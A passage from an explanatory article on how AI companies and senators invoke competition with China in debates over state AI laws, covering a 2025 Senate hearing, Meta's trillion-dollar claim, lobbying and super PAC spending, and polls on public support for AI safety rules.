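Smith also estimated the length of the delay he described, which Lehane had not done when he argued against state laws. He told the committee that Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for a data centre in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. A delay that long could matter a great deal in a race with a lead of seven or eight months. But AI regulation did not cause it, and Congress could shorten it without changing any state AI law.

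Senators used the race with China to support their own projects. Ted Budd of North Carolina promoted a bill to speed up permits, and Dan Sullivan invited the companies to Alaska for its natural gas and cold weather. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois said that cutting the budgets of national laboratories would do more harm than America's enemies could dream of. Some of these may be good ideas, but the senators could all appeal to China because hardly anyone in the room asked how much each proposal would affect the race.

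### Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 Altman wanted a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Two years later, Cruz asked what would happen to the race if the government had to approve AI systems in advance, and Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." A licence is a form of advance approval, so he was rejecting something close to his earlier proposal.

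Cruz asked about a "heavy-handed" process like Europe's. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing that. Cruz also said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed the bill and the governor had vetoed it.

Schatz asked Altman whether it was enough for companies to regulate themselves. Altman said no, but said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He did not say what he had learned, or why the danger from advanced models no longer justified a licence, as it had in 2023.

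Altman was still open to some oversight. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that rules should depend on risk, and he called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's process. But when Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the government's standards agency, NIST, needed to set AI standards, he was the only witness who did not say yes. He thought such standards could help but weren't necessary.

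Altman said that OpenAI often had to launch new products later in the European Union than elsewhere, and offered this as evidence that regulation does harm. Such delays disadvantage Europeans, but they don't show that the rules slowed OpenAI's research or helped a Chinese company. A Chinese company selling in Europe would have to follow the same rules.

Smith drew a different lesson from Europe and, unlike Altman, used international competition as a reason to regulate. He said most large American companies now followed European privacy law even at home because Congress had never passed a general privacy law. "You must do something," he said, arguing that the United States needed a light set of AI rules of its own if it wanted to influence other countries' rules.

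At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI laws, or another form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". The others also favoured a federal approach. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". Two weeks later, the House voted for a ten-year moratorium that included no federal reviews.

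### Kaplan's trillion dollars

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made the argument on television the day after Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025. He said the Chinese government was "removing obstacles" for its AI companies and adding huge amounts of energy for their data centres (Fox Business, *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*). He did not mention that China requires those companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

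That autumn Kaplan told the publisher of Axios that the Chinese were "all in on AI and super intelligence" and would invest "a trillion dollars between now and 2030". The interview appeared as *Inside the AI race*, which Axios labelled as a message from Meta, so it was closer to advertising than to journalism. Kaplan gave no source for the trillion-dollar figure, and China's published AI plans give little support to his statement about superintelligence.

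Meta had used a similar figure in November 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The figure may come from a 2020 plan, reported by the Taipei Times (2020), for China to invest about $1.4 trillion over six years. But that money was for 5G networks, cameras and sensors as well as AI, and the plan ended in 2025.

Alternatively, someone may have confused yuan with dollars. The Bank of China's five-year pledge of 1 trillion yuan, made in January 2025, matches Kaplan's number and dates but is worth only about $140 billion. The pledge can't explain what Meta said in 2024, though, and no firm evidence links either plan to Kaplan's claim.

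Later reports suggest that the Chinese state plans to spend much less on AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a five-year plan for data centres across the country, which comes to about $59 billion a year. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) said that officials had announced the same total in January 2025, and called it "peanuts". Private companies will also spend money, so Kaplan's total is not impossible.

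Even if Kaplan's figure of a trillion dollars over five years was right, it amounts to $200 billion a year, less than a third of what the Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend on computing in 2026. The comparison suggests that companies like his are far ahead, though he presented the figure as a reason to worry that China would outspend them.

He also complained that state legislators had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025, but did not mention that few of them became law.

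### Lobbying and super PACs

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Google spent more than $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Anthropic had spent less than $1 million in 2024. The totals cover everything a company lobbied on, including privacy, taxes and children's safety, so they don't measure spending on arguments about China.

The AI industry raised much more for elections. Its main group is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in the bank, according to NOTUS. The main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors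 Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the search company Perplexity.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) gave a lower figure of $50 million from Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and other technology leaders. The two totals seem to differ mainly because NOTUS counted the whole network. Brockman donated as an individual, and NOTUS did not list OpenAI among the main donors, although journalists often describe the super PAC as OpenAI's.

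Leading the Future wants Congress to set national AI rules in place of different state laws. When it launched in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that would let China overtake the United States. Lehane made the same argument about state laws, and Leading the Future has enough money to affect a politician's career.

Meta set up its own super PACs, mainly for state elections, and had put about $65 million into them by February 2026. When it introduced one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, it warned that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation. State elections are a logical target for a company that objects to state laws, especially while Congress can't agree on preempting them.

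Anthropic supported the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to Democratic and Republican super PACs. Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded the Public First groups with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The groups want AI companies to disclose more about safety, and they oppose preemption unless Congress passes strong federal rules. They also support export controls on chips, so both sides of the campaign could say they were trying to keep America ahead of China.

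### China in the advertisements

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 the group said that state laws like his would slow American companies and help China win the race. In its advertisements to voters, the group instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the federal immigration agency. Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's main donors, co-founded Palantir.

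The choice makes sense as a tactic. Democrats in Manhattan were angry about deportations, and few of them would have chosen a member of Congress because of a state law on frontier models. The cryptocurrency industry had done much the same in 2024, when its super PACs spent more than $130 million, largely on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. But the people running the campaign would presumably have brought up China if they had thought it would sway these voters.

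The network used China more directly when promoting a policy. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, began a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law in November 2025. WIRED reported in 2026 that the nonprofit was also paying social-media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Viewers may find such a message more persuasive from someone they already follow, and they need to know who paid for it to judge it properly.

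Public First's groups also cited competition with China. One of their first campaigns praised Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, for trying to keep advanced chips out of China. The campaign used the rivalry to argue for more regulation, much as Anthropic had in its filing. Another campaign supported Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, for her work on protecting children online.

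### What the money bought

In March 2026 Leading the Future supported three Republicans in House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, spending at least $500,000 on each, and all three won. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million on the midterm elections. In April the group pledged $1.5 million for three more Republicans, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News.

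These early wins are weak evidence that the money changed results. Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates the group chose in April, and a super PAC can build an impressive record by backing likely winners. The group may still benefit, since a new member of Congress will probably remember who helped.

By late June the group had taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But groups that favour safety rules had spent more than those that favour lighter rules, nearly $28 million compared with about $22 million across 35 elections, according to a count by Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, separately counted $43.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races by mid-July, WYSU (2026) reported.

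The industry still had far more money left. Leading the Future had about $31 million in July, while Public First's Republican super PAC had less than $315,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, a new group backed by technology workers who want AI safety rules, had almost $400,000. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Public First Action is a nonprofit that can pass money to its super PACs as needed, and it had given one of them nearly $10 million in the latest reporting period.

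The primary in Bores's district was the first in which both sides fought over the same seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune afterwards that supporters of regulation had wanted to be able to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion", but did not get that victory. Fortune concluded that AI companies were also getting "very little in return" for their spending across the country. Kovacevich thought it was too early to call either strategy a success or a failure.

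These figures run only to July, so they leave out most of the general election campaign and how many of each side's candidates won in November.

### Whether the argument persuades voters

Polls suggest that many Americans accept the companies' premise but reject their conclusion. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership over China, surveyed 3,128 adults. About four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

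Gallup also asked people whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Republicans chose the rules almost as often as Democrats did (79% and 88%).

The question was fair in telling people that rules might slow development, but it did not say that a slower America might fall behind China, which is the companies' main point. Some of the 80% might have changed their minds if they had heard that. Others might have replied that rules needn't make America lose its lead, which the question also left out. The poll measured existing opinion, so it can't show whether a message about China would change it.

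Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, tested this in a 2018 experiment with 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to read a nationalist message about AI, a message about the dangers of an arms race, a message about humanity's common interests, or, in the control group, none of these. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

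People who had read about the dangers of an arms race supported cooperation more than military investment. The other groups, including those who had read the nationalist message, supported the two about equally. Many people saw no conflict between them, and 29% agreed with both. Similarly, most people in Gallup's poll wanted America to be ahead and also wanted safety rules.

However, Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and diplomacy, more than four years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. Neither their experiment nor Gallup's poll isolates the effect of the China-competition argument on support for regulation. To measure that, a researcher would have to describe the same safety rule to everyone, tell some of them, chosen at random, that it could help China overtake the United States, and compare the two groups' answers. A third group should hear both the argument and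 the best reply to it, because voters in a real campaign usually hear both sides.
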